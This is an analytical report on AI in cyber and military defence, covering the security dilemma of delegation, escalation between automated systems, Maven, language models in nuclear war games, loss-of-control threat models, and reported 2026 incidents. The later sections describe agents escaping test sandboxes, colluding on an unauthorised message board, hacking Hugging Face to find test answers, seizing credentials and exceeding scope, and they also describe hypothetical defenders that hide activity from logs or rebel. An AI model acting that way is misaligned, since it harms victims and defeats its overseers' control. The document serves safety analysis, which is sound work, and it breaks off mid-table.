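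A rough calculation can compare this gain with the loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI is introduced, 36.5% when it is on, and 22.4% when it is later off. Patients are then better off on average than they were before AI if it is on for more than about 43% of examinations. If the gain is only 2.2 points, as in routine practice, it has to be on for more than about 73%. A clinic whose AI almost never fails would be well above both thresholds, so its patients would be better off on average even if its doctors had lost some skill.

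Defenders cannot rely on average availability, because attackers can cause an outage or wait for one. If an AI defender works 99% of the time but 10% of serious attacks come during the other 1%, it is available for only 90% of serious attacks. A shared AI can also repeat one mistake "at a massive scale", as an expert quoted by Science Media Centre said of medicine.

Adding a machine does not always improve the whole system. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Counting human errors also misses some of what people contribute, since an operator who departs from the procedure may cause one accident but prevent another. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in how people work is indispensable, and that few procedures or automated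 systems would work without it.

### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would randomly assign similar security teams to work with or without AI for several months, then give every team the same realistic attacks. The teams without AI should practise regularly and have good conventional tools, since otherwise they might do worse simply because they were poorly prepared. The testers would also run the AI by itself. If a team using the AI caught no more of the AI's mistakes than the AI caught alone, the people on that team would not be providing an effective check on it.

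Some attacks should come while the AI is working well, some when it gives wrong advice or no alert, and some after the testers have withdrawn it. The AI's errors have to be about as rare as in real use, because operators who see too many planted failures will stop trusting it, as Bainbridge warned. Observing enough rare errors takes a large but feasible test. Twenty analysts who each handle 200 alerts a day would see 240,000 alerts in 60 working days. If the AI got one in 1,000 wrong, the testers could observe 240 mistakes.

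The testers should count needless shutdowns as well as missed attacks, and weight both by the harm they would cause. They should also keep measuring the team's performance for some weeks after withdrawing the AI. If the team recovers within a day or two, its attention had probably lapsed, which could be cheap to fix. A recovery that takes months means the team had lost the skill and the company had been paying for a fallback that did not work.

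## Military and nuclear defence at machine speed

Armed forces may let AI make decisions they would rather make themselves, because they fear that an opponent's machines will act first. Because these systems act so quickly, a mistake could start or widen a war before anyone with authority knows about it.

### Why both sides delegate more than they want

Suppose two rival navies each need ten minutes to identify an approaching aircraft and decide whether to fire. One navy cuts this to two minutes by letting software identify the aircraft. The other could now lose ships before its officers reach a decision, so it automates identification and lets software choose the weapon as well. The first navy has lost its lead and can regain it only by removing another human step. Both navies now have less control, and the balance between them is about the same as before.

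Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), calls this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to become safer make other states less safe. A game with invented numbers shows why it is hard to escape. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to keep people in charge of decisions to fire or delegate those decisions to machines. Being faster than the opponent adds 4 to a state's score, and being slower subtracts 4. Each state that delegates also creates a risk of accidental war, which subtracts 2 from both scores because both would have to fight it. Each cell gives A's score, then B's.

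| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| A delegates | 2, −6 | −4, −4 |

Whatever B does, A does better by delegating to AI. A gets 2 instead of 0 if B keeps people in charge, and −4 instead of −6 if B delegates. The same is true for B, so both delegate and get −4, because their speed advantages cancel out while their accident risks add up. Both would have got 0 if they had kept people in charge.

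States that only want to defend themselves may face a different game. Suppose that being slower still lowers a state's payoff by 4, but being faster raises it by only 1. A state that delegates while its opponent keeps people in charge now gets −1, so neither side wants to go first. Each would still delegate if it believed the other already had. Both could stay at a payoff of 0 if each could see that the other's officers were really in charge, but this is hard to verify because a change in software may be invisible from outside.

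In both games, delegation stops being worthwhile once the accident harm that each side adds exceeds 4. This may help explain why states that automate the defence of their ships are reluctant to automate nuclear launches.

None of this requires an arms race in the usual sense of rapidly rising military spending. Scharre rejected that label in 2021, citing an estimate that AI research took about 0.7% of the US defence budget. By 2026 the budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, according to *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* in Tom's Hardware. That is about 1.3% of the total, though it does not count the same things as the 0.7% estimate.

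Competition can also reduce testing. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The pressure came from a funding deadline, so armed forces can skip tests even without a rival. In March 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office, according to a longer version of the Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reposted.

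### Danzig's case against trusting superiority

Winning the race would not remove the risk of accidents. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that superiority is not the same as security. Deterrence works by influencing an enemy's decision to attack, so it cannot prevent a malfunction. Danzig expects accidents, unforeseen behaviour and sabotage as complex, opaque technologies interact. Rivals also copy new technologies quickly and may spend less on safety, so the United States could be harmed by a rival's accident with a technology that Americans invented.

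Danzig also thinks that keeping "humans in the loop" brings little benefit, and less over time. He wants the United States to plan for accidents as well as attacks, design systems that can recover from failure, and agree with its opponents on reporting systems and contingency plans. He does not ask it to give up its lead. He says this work has to start at the design stage, because regaining control of a technology after becoming dependent on it is extremely difficult and may be impossible.

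Danzig concedes that nobody can reliably estimate these risks, so he cannot show that they outweigh the benefits of superiority. He does give reasons to think that the risk from accidents is greater than armed forces assume and that it rises as more states acquire the technology. But a state that dropped out of the race would still be exposed to other states' accidents, so his argument supports safety work with rivals more strongly than restraint by one side.

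### How two obedient defences can escalate

Two automated defences can escalate a crisis even when both work as their designers intended. Suppose two countries each let software control the drones near a disputed border, and both systems are set to match the other side's activity and add 20% for safety. One country sends 10 drones to look at a fishing boat. The other sends 12, the first raises its number to about 14, and the 13th response brings one side's total to more than 100. This takes 13 minutes if each response takes a minute. If officers had to approve each response at a daily meeting, it would take almost two weeks, and officials from the two countries would probably have spoken by then.

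More generally, if one system responds with *a* times the activity it sees and the other with *b* times, each full exchange multiplies the activity by *a* × *b*. The activity grows if this product is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. When a system that responds at 1.2 faces one that responds at 0.8, the activity dies away because the product is 0.96, but when it faces a copy of itself, the activity grows because the product is 1.44. Neither country can find out which will happen by testing only its own system, and each has military reasons to keep its system's rules secret.

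In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre used the term "flash war" for the military equivalent of stock-market crashes like the one of May 2010. US regulators later found that prices in one important futures market stabilised that day after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

Rival states would have to agree on such pauses, because they have no equivalent of the market regulator that can force them on everyone. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most absurd trades of 2010, but a missile strike cannot be undone. Physical forces are more constrained than trading, however. Ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to move, and they run out of fuel and ammunition, which gives people some chance to intervene. Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar point out in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) that these limits do not apply to software agents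 in computer networks. A flash war is therefore easier to imagine between cyber weapons than between fleets. No known war has started this way, so the case for the danger rests on reasoning and analogy.

### What US forces use in 2026

The Maven Smart System is the main AI system of the US armed forces, and NATO also uses it. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a "program of record", which brings stable, long-term funding, according to a Reuters report published by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). US forces were carrying out thousands of strikes on Iran at the time. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

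Maven has also spread beyond targeting into supply, readiness and budget data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older IT systems (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). This probably saves money and trouble, but it leaves the Pentagon with fewer systems to fall back on if Maven fails.

The claim that 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000 seems to come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. According to Tom's Hardware, the corps matched the output of a targeting cell from the Iraq war. Sensors, networks and weapons have also improved since that war, so AI does not account for all of the gain.

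Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the agency that then oversaw Maven, said Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people split them equally, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That is the system's maximum rate, and the actual pace seems to have been slower. Maven reportedly helped process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. If ten reviewers had been on duty at all times, each target would have had about 14 minutes of one person's time.

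Palantir says that people select and approve the targets, but their ability to catch errors depends partly on where their information comes from. Whitworth also said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", according to SoylentNews. If reviewers check a machine's recommendation against a report from the same machine, they may have no independent reason to disagree, even with 14 minutes to review it.

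The armed forces also use general-purpose language models. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon began to remove after its dispute with the company, and the department's own AI portal offers models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Outsiders can see little of how staff use them. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged the Pentagon to publish more about its AI office after a rebranding ordered by President Trump.

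Automation in missile defence is much older than language models. Scharre notes that armed forces already need it to protect ships, bases and vehicles from rockets and missiles. A missile that flies just above the sea at 300 metres a second and comes into a ship's view at 30 kilometres will hit in 100 seconds. At three times that speed, the crew has about half a minute. People can decide beforehand when the system may fire, but they have little time to judge each shot. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft after misidentifying them as missiles.

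There is usually more time to defend a whole country against long-range missiles, unless the aim is to destroy them while their engines are still burning, a phase that lasts roughly three to five minutes. The Golden Dome shield that Trump announced in May 2025 is meant to include interceptors in space that could do this. Waiting for a president's approval would probably take too long, so these interceptors would have to fire under rules that people had approved in advance.

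### Language models in war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested how five language models behave when they make a country's decisions in a crisis. In each run, eight copies of one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation during a game. The models built up their armed forces even in a scenario that began without a conflict.

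Simulated nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one, and nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time. Rivera and colleagues had given some countries opposing goals, which made conflict more likely. They present the work as a proof of concept, and all of the models they tested are now obsolete.

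*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

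In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Three games involved a move to all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 picked a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents changed it to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

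GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios. Even so, a model that seems restrained in tests without a deadline may behave differently in an emergency, when people are most likely to want its advice.

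The rules of Payne's games are a good reason not to read the 95% as a forecast. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. A concession therefore usually meant losing ground. The models also received instructions to play particular characters, including an unpredictable leader with a taste for risk. A real leader would have to think about allies, the deaths of citizens, and advisers who might refuse to cooperate. The sample of 21 games is also too small for precise percentages.

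A much larger test produced less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models from US and Chinese developers to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, though the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

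The two results conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest of the gap may come from Payne's rules and from each move provoking the next.

For anyone who wants a model's advice, the most troubling result from Jensen and colleagues may be how often the answers changed. They put each question to each model five times, with the options in a different order. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer would have to ask several times to discover this inconsistency, and even consistent answers can be wrong.

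The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose the threat or use of nuclear weapons 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their results cannot show whether the models are more dangerous advisers than people.

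### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. His job was to pass such warnings up the chain of command, where leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He reported a malfunction instead, because the system was new and he did not fully trust it, he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

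Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. But relations between the Soviet Union and the United States were terrible, since Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The satellite system was not AI in the modern sense, and a better one might not have made the mistake. Petrov was useful because he had knowledge that the system did not use and could check a separate source. An officer with one minute to decide and only one screen to consult would have been much less useful.

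Arithmetic also supports his doubts. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and a warning system catches every real attack but gives one false alarm every ten years. It will give about 100 false alarms for each true one, so without other evidence, an alarm is about 99% likely to be false. If AI cut the false alarms to one a century, an alarm would still be about 91% likely to be false. Fewer false alarms would help, but officers who had never seen one might be more likely to believe the next alarm. In a severe crisis a real attack is more likely, so an alarm is also more likely to be real.

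### What promises of human control leave open

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and all of them except North Korea and Israel have made some kind of statement that people will stay in control of decisions to use them, according to Jensen and colleagues. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and jointly affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

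These commitments are useful. If states fear being slower than their rivals more than they want a speed advantage, a promise that each side believes could keep both from delegating decisions to AI. But the statement of November 2024 did not set up inspections or define human control. A president with six minutes to decide could keep the promise while choosing from three options that one model had drafted in response to a warning that another had classified.

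The promises also cover only nuclear weapons, but other systems may be involved in the events that lead to their use. In a 2018 Carnegie Endowment report, James Acton warned that nuclear weapons and their command systems were becoming entangled with non-nuclear technologies such as cyber weapons, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. For example, an automated defence could disable a satellite to protect troops from conventional missiles. If the satellite also warns of nuclear attack, its owner may think a nuclear strike is coming, even though nobody delegated a nuclear decision to a machine.

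Dubber and Lazar describe a possible "cyber dead hand", an AI system that would attack an enemy's electricity, fuel and water if its own government were destroyed or cut off. Such an attack could cause mass deaths without breaking any promise about nuclear launches. They think the system would appeal to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons, and that states may deploy such agents before testing them fully. They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one by 2025.

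### When AI gives people more time

AI could also make war less likely. A government that sees an attack being prepared has time to negotiate, move its forces out of danger or warn the attacker that surprise has failed. A government that can shoot down a few missiles can wait to find out whether a single launch was a mistake instead of treating it as the start of a full attack. Rivera and colleagues list other arguments for using language models, including that they can process more information than people and may make fewer emotional decisions.

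Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Analysts need 12 minutes to confirm the warning, and the armed forces need 8 to carry out an order, which leaves the country's leaders 10 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to 4 minutes, the leaders have 18. Faster analysis could matter more than any other use of AI in defence, because leaders could use the extra time to check a second sensor or call the other side.

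The time that AI saves can be lost in two ways. If an opponent moves its missiles closer, so that they arrive in 20 minutes, leaders have 8 minutes, fewer than they had before the AI. The armed forces may also use the saved time to act faster. Stanley sums up the Pentagon's goal as "making better decisions faster" and wants both speed and quality, but a commander who can review a target in half the time may choose to strike twice as many targets.

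A missile shield that would stop a small accidental launch might also stop the weakened retaliation of a country that had already been attacked. A country that fears this may build more missiles or plan to launch them earlier, which would leave everyone less time to decide. Defences that protect a ship or a base are less threatening than a shield over a whole country.

| Use of AI | Effect on the time people have | What it depends on |
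|---|---|---|
| Comparing warnings from satellites and radar | Adds time | The sensors are independent, and leaders use the minutes to check |
| Planning supplies and repairs | Usually adds time | Staff can correct a bad plan before anyone acts on it |
| Shooting down missiles near a ship or base | Removes time to judge each shot, but can give leaders time before they retaliate | The system rarely mistakes friendly or civilian aircraft for missiles |
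| Recommending targets | Can do either | Commanders use the saved time to check targets or to strike more of them |
| Drafting options in a nuclear crisis | Can do either | Advisers have time to question the options and add their own |
| Retaliating automatically | Removes time | Nobody may be able to stop it after a false alarm |

Commanders could set a minimum review time for each target an AI system recommends and require evidence from a source outside that system. At 15 minutes per target, ten reviewers could approve at most 40 targets an hour, however many the software proposed. That limit would be easy to keep in a one-sided air campaign, but much harder to keep against an enemy whose own machines were also selecting targets.

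## When the AI defender cannot be trusted

An AI defender could also do harm by working against the people it protects. To defend a hospital's network, for example, it has to read every machine's traffic, hold the administrator rights needed to cut off an infected computer, act without waiting for approval, and know which flaws are still unfixed. An intruder might spend weeks trying to get all of this. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps, and a defender with administrator rights would start close to the last one.

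Misconduct by an AI defender would be hard to recognise. Disconnecting a machine, resetting a password and deleting a file are normal defensive actions, but a saboteur would do the same things. People also judge these actions largely from logs and alerts that the defender supplies, and a misaligned defender could leave its own activity out of them.

### Exposed before anything goes wrong

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", which society enters once a sufficiently capable AI has, or could get for itself, enough resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control if something sets it off. The paper compares this state to a bomb whose wires and explosives are in place but which has not yet exploded. Daily life may look as safe as before.

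Misalignment could cause a catastrophe, but so could a "pure malfunction", an error in a system whose aims are fine. For example, when users asked some early GPT models about one very rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. This was harmless in a chatbot, but a similar error could be disastrous in a system that disconnects power lines. Stix and colleagues argue that the danger would remain even if researchers solved misalignment, because nobody can prove in advance that a complex system will never malfunction.

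People can make themselves vulnerable to an AI by giving it broad permissions, perhaps because they misjudge the risk or fear falling behind a competitor. A capable AI could also make them vulnerable by gaining access that nobody meant it to have. Signing an ordinary contract for an AI defender may be enough to create this vulnerability, since the defender needs broad access to do its job.

Being vulnerable in this sense is different from being dependent. A bank may depend entirely on a model that flags suspicious payments, but the model cannot take over the bank if that is all it can do. An agent with administrator rights could ruin a bank that is only testing it and would manage well without it. The combination is most dangerous, because people who discover that they cannot trust their defender may depend on it too much to switch it off.

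Stix and colleagues use the term "suspended" loss of control for harm that has not happened yet but will. The AI may still be gathering resources, or safeguards may be holding it back, and people may not know which. Each new deployment or permission changes the risk, so they compare every deployment to a roll of the dice. If each change had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a loss of control, an organisation that made 50 changes a year would have about a 5% chance of losing control within one year and a 39% chance within ten.

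Stix and colleagues also argue that society will probably enter the state of vulnerability and that most paths from there lead to a loss of control. This part is less convincing, because they give no probabilities, and counting the branches of a diagram does not show how likely each one is. A recurring risk also does not have to add up to certainty. If the risk were 5% in the first year and halved every year as safeguards improved, the total would never reach 10%. They reason that people should assume the worst because nobody can prove that they are safe. That is a sensible rule for preparing, but it does not show that the worst is likely.

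A malfunction can be reversible even when the software has broad access. CrowdStrike's faulty update was a pure malfunction in software with deep access to millions of machines, and almost all of them were working again within ten days. Stix and colleagues allow for such differences with three categories: minor "deviations"; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but can still be contained; and "strict" loss of control, in which humanity dies out.

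### A defender that turns on its operators

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how AI systems might turn on people who have come to rely on them. Developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well. A system that wanted influence for its own purposes would also perform well, because people give more influence to useful systems. If developers then favour systems that seem well behaved, they reward the appearance of good behaviour, when they wanted systems that actually behave well.

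Christiano does not know how often training will produce systems like this. He is somewhat reassured that training changes a system gradually, so it may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending. But he still thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

In his account, such systems begin by providing good services and sensible advice. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated police system starts seizing resources to prevent its own shutdown. People deal with these failures, but if they do so very well, they may never get the medium-sized warning that would have prompted a bigger response. Eventually society relies on so much automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and the influence-seeking systems then have less reason to cooperate.

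Suppose an AI defender that seeks influence can expect 20 units of it if it cooperates, 100 if it rebels and wins, and none if it rebels and loses. Cooperation is the better choice as long as a rebellion has less than a 20% chance of success. If growing dependence raises that chance from 5% to 30%, rebellion becomes the better choice, even though nobody has retrained the system or changed its aims. Ten years of cooperation while the chance was low would not have revealed this danger.

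Christiano expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery is hardest. People are also likely to give AI defenders the most authority at those times. Alternatively, without any visible catastrophe, military leaders might issue an order, find that the automated forces do not carry it out, and then discover that their attempts to regain control depend on the same machines. Developers can use AI to supervise other AI, but Christiano warns that the pressures that push the supervised systems to seek influence may also act on the supervisor.

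Christiano says that any precise version of this scenario is very unlikely. The argument about incentives is more general, but it only applies to an AI that has lasting aims of its own and can recognise when rebellion would succeed. A defender without such aims could still do enormous damage by malfunctioning. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If a malfunctioning defender locked every engineer out of a power grid, neither the engineers nor the AI would control the grid.

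### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control gradually, even if every AI does what its owner wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. People visibly influence institutions by voting and spending, but states also need workers to pay taxes, officials to run the administration and soldiers to fight. A government that treats these people too badly puts itself at risk.

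Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, and if a government badly harms the population it recruits from, its own forces may overthrow it or let others do so. If AI takes over their work, the government loses these reasons for restraint. Better surveillance could also let it stop protests before they grow. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a state that lives on oil revenue, which depends less on its citizens' taxes and so has less reason to listen to them.

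An AI system could still refuse orders if its developer designed it to. Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans was a limit of this kind, and the Pentagon's response suggests how hard a government may fight one. But the power to refuse then belongs to one company instead of thousands of individual soldiers and officials, and a government that builds its own models can remove that power altogether.

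Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that accounts like this leave out too much of society. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so he expects conflict, reversals and sudden changes of direction. He thinks the greatest disruption may come from the expectation of very advanced AI, before it exists.

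Jedlička's criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. This would make resistance harder but not impossible. But resistance needs some kind of power, and automated security forces would remove one of the oldest kinds. The criticism is therefore strongest while people still staff the army and the police.

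Gradual loss of control can also end suddenly. Chin describes it as many smaller disruptions that weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. A country might automate its security forces over twenty years without any of the systems misbehaving. If one then failed or acted against its operators, the country would have few people left who could respond.

| | AI turns on its operators | Institutions stop needing people |
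|---|---|---|
| Does it need a misaligned AI? | Yes | No |
| What makes it possible | People cannot recover if many systems fail together | Governments can tax, govern and fight without their citizens' help |
| Early signs | Systems that resist correction, or small failures that look deliberate | Fewer people in positions where a refusal would matter |
| Would better alignment with the owner's wishes prevent it? | Largely | No, and it could help an oppressive owner |

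### What AI models did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research institute METR found that about 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

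OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to work alone and offline, but the agents found ways to communicate and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an experimental model meant only for internal research, which was running with fewer safeguards than the company's public products.

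The test may have encouraged this behaviour, because some of its tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring also checked how they had found the answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

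Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One paused for this reason, but another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. This is worrying for anyone who wants groups of agents to defend a network, because pressure from other agents may override one agent's caution.

OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening and missed or failed to act on several signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One OpenAI team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July did not realise how serious the problem was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

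An agent exceeds its scope when it uses unauthorised methods or targets to finish its task. It seeks power when it gathers access or influence for purposes beyond the task, or resists people who try to stop it. Most of the evidence about Hugging Face suggests that agents exceeded their scope. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously.

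OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access that might help the group. That is closer to seeking power, even though the group had formed to pass a test. The difference matters for prevention because an agent that merely exceeds its scope might stop if it were allowed to give up on an impossible task, but one that wanted power for its own sake would not.

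Anthropic's models also broke into real systems. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model were responsible, and the tests, some from as early as April, had been set up incorrectly. A model in a badly configured test may be unable to tell a real target from a simulated one, so these breaches may be better evidence of the testers' mistakes than of the models' aims, though the victims' systems were still compromised.

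AISI tested in a simulated environment whether models would stay within their scope. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous hacking were switched off for Astra. The figures include only completed attacks, so Sol's lower rate might reflect less skill rather than fewer attempts.

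OpenAI had a similar problem with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had cancelled the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. It is encouraging that the tests found the problem before customers relied on the model, but one of the leading developers still could not reliably keep its newest model within bounds.

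METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tasks the agents completed properly. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to solve the problem.

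None of this shows how often an AI defender would misbehave. The models were carrying out attacks, mostly with fewer safeguards than the versions ordinary customers get. But vetted defenders also use models with fewer safeguards, because the standard ones refuse too much of their work. The test conditions are therefore closer to real defence than they may seem.

A defender's task can also resemble the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test. An agent that has to keep every intruder out of a network can never finish, so it may keep looking for stronger measures. It might trace an attack to an innocent company's server and break into that server to stop the attack. Its owner might then have to explain the break-in, even though the agent would not be seeking power.

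### Does postponing failure make it worse?

An AI defender that works for years might only be delaying a larger disaster. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a similar argument about AI safety measures in general in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse.

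Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious AI failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present, as a puzzle, an argument that people should not make AI safer. They want anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is wrong. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

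The puzzle applies worryingly well to AI defence. The water company, for example, feels safe enough to remove its hand-operated valves, and would then suffer more harm if its AI failed.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, because safety depends on fallible people and gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, whereas causing damage takes no such precision. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a brief period in which it fell behind could be catastrophic.

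The premise that failure is certain holds for any constant risk over an unlimited time, but people also care about how long they stay safe. Suppose a failure would do 10 units of damage this year and 10% more each year after that. The table shows the average losses over 20 years for different levels of risk.

| Chance of failure each year | Chance of at least one failure in 20 years | Average loss if only the first failure counts | Average loss if failures can recur |
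|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 15.4 | 114.5 |
| 10% | 88% | 18.2 | 57.3 |
| 5% | 64% | 15.7 | 28.6 |
| 2% | 33% | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| 1% | 18% | 5.1 | 5.7 |

If only the first failure counts, cutting the risk from 20% to 10% increases the average loss, just as Cappelen and colleagues warn. Cutting it to 5% returns the average loss to about its original level, and further reductions are clearly worthwhile. The puzzle is therefore a good argument against modest safety improvements that encourage people to take much bigger risks, but a poor one against large improvements, unless people have no hope of achieving them.

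If failures can recur, every reduction in risk helps. Cappelen and colleagues compare AI development to climbing, and reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. But a low fall, like an early AI failure, protects the climber only if it stops her from climbing higher. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and strengthened its safeguards, but kept developing more capable models. When an early failure does not stop AI from becoming more powerful, refusing safety measures just adds smaller disasters before the large ones.

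Cappelen and colleagues themselves discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, because the town becomes the first target, but it is obviously the right thing to do. They answer that an AI catastrophe is less certain than these attacks. They also warn that AI that seems safe may attract more money and so make the catastrophe happen sooner.

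The second premise does not hold for measures that also limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handholds fixed to the cliff might be a good idea, since the climber could grab them as she fell. A fix for a software flaw is a little like a handhold, because it stays in place if the AI that found it later fails. Whether the third premise holds depends on people as much as on AI. For example, a water company that installs an AI defender but keeps its hand-operated valves adds little to the damage it would suffer if the defender failed.

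### Giving the AI less to do

The best reply to these worries is that an AI can do much useful defensive work without people trusting it completely. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the access and permissions that its task needs. An AI needs very little of either to search a copy of a program for flaws, though it would need a great deal of both to guard a whole society.

| Task | What the AI needs | What a misaligned AI could do | How people can check |
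|---|---|---|---|
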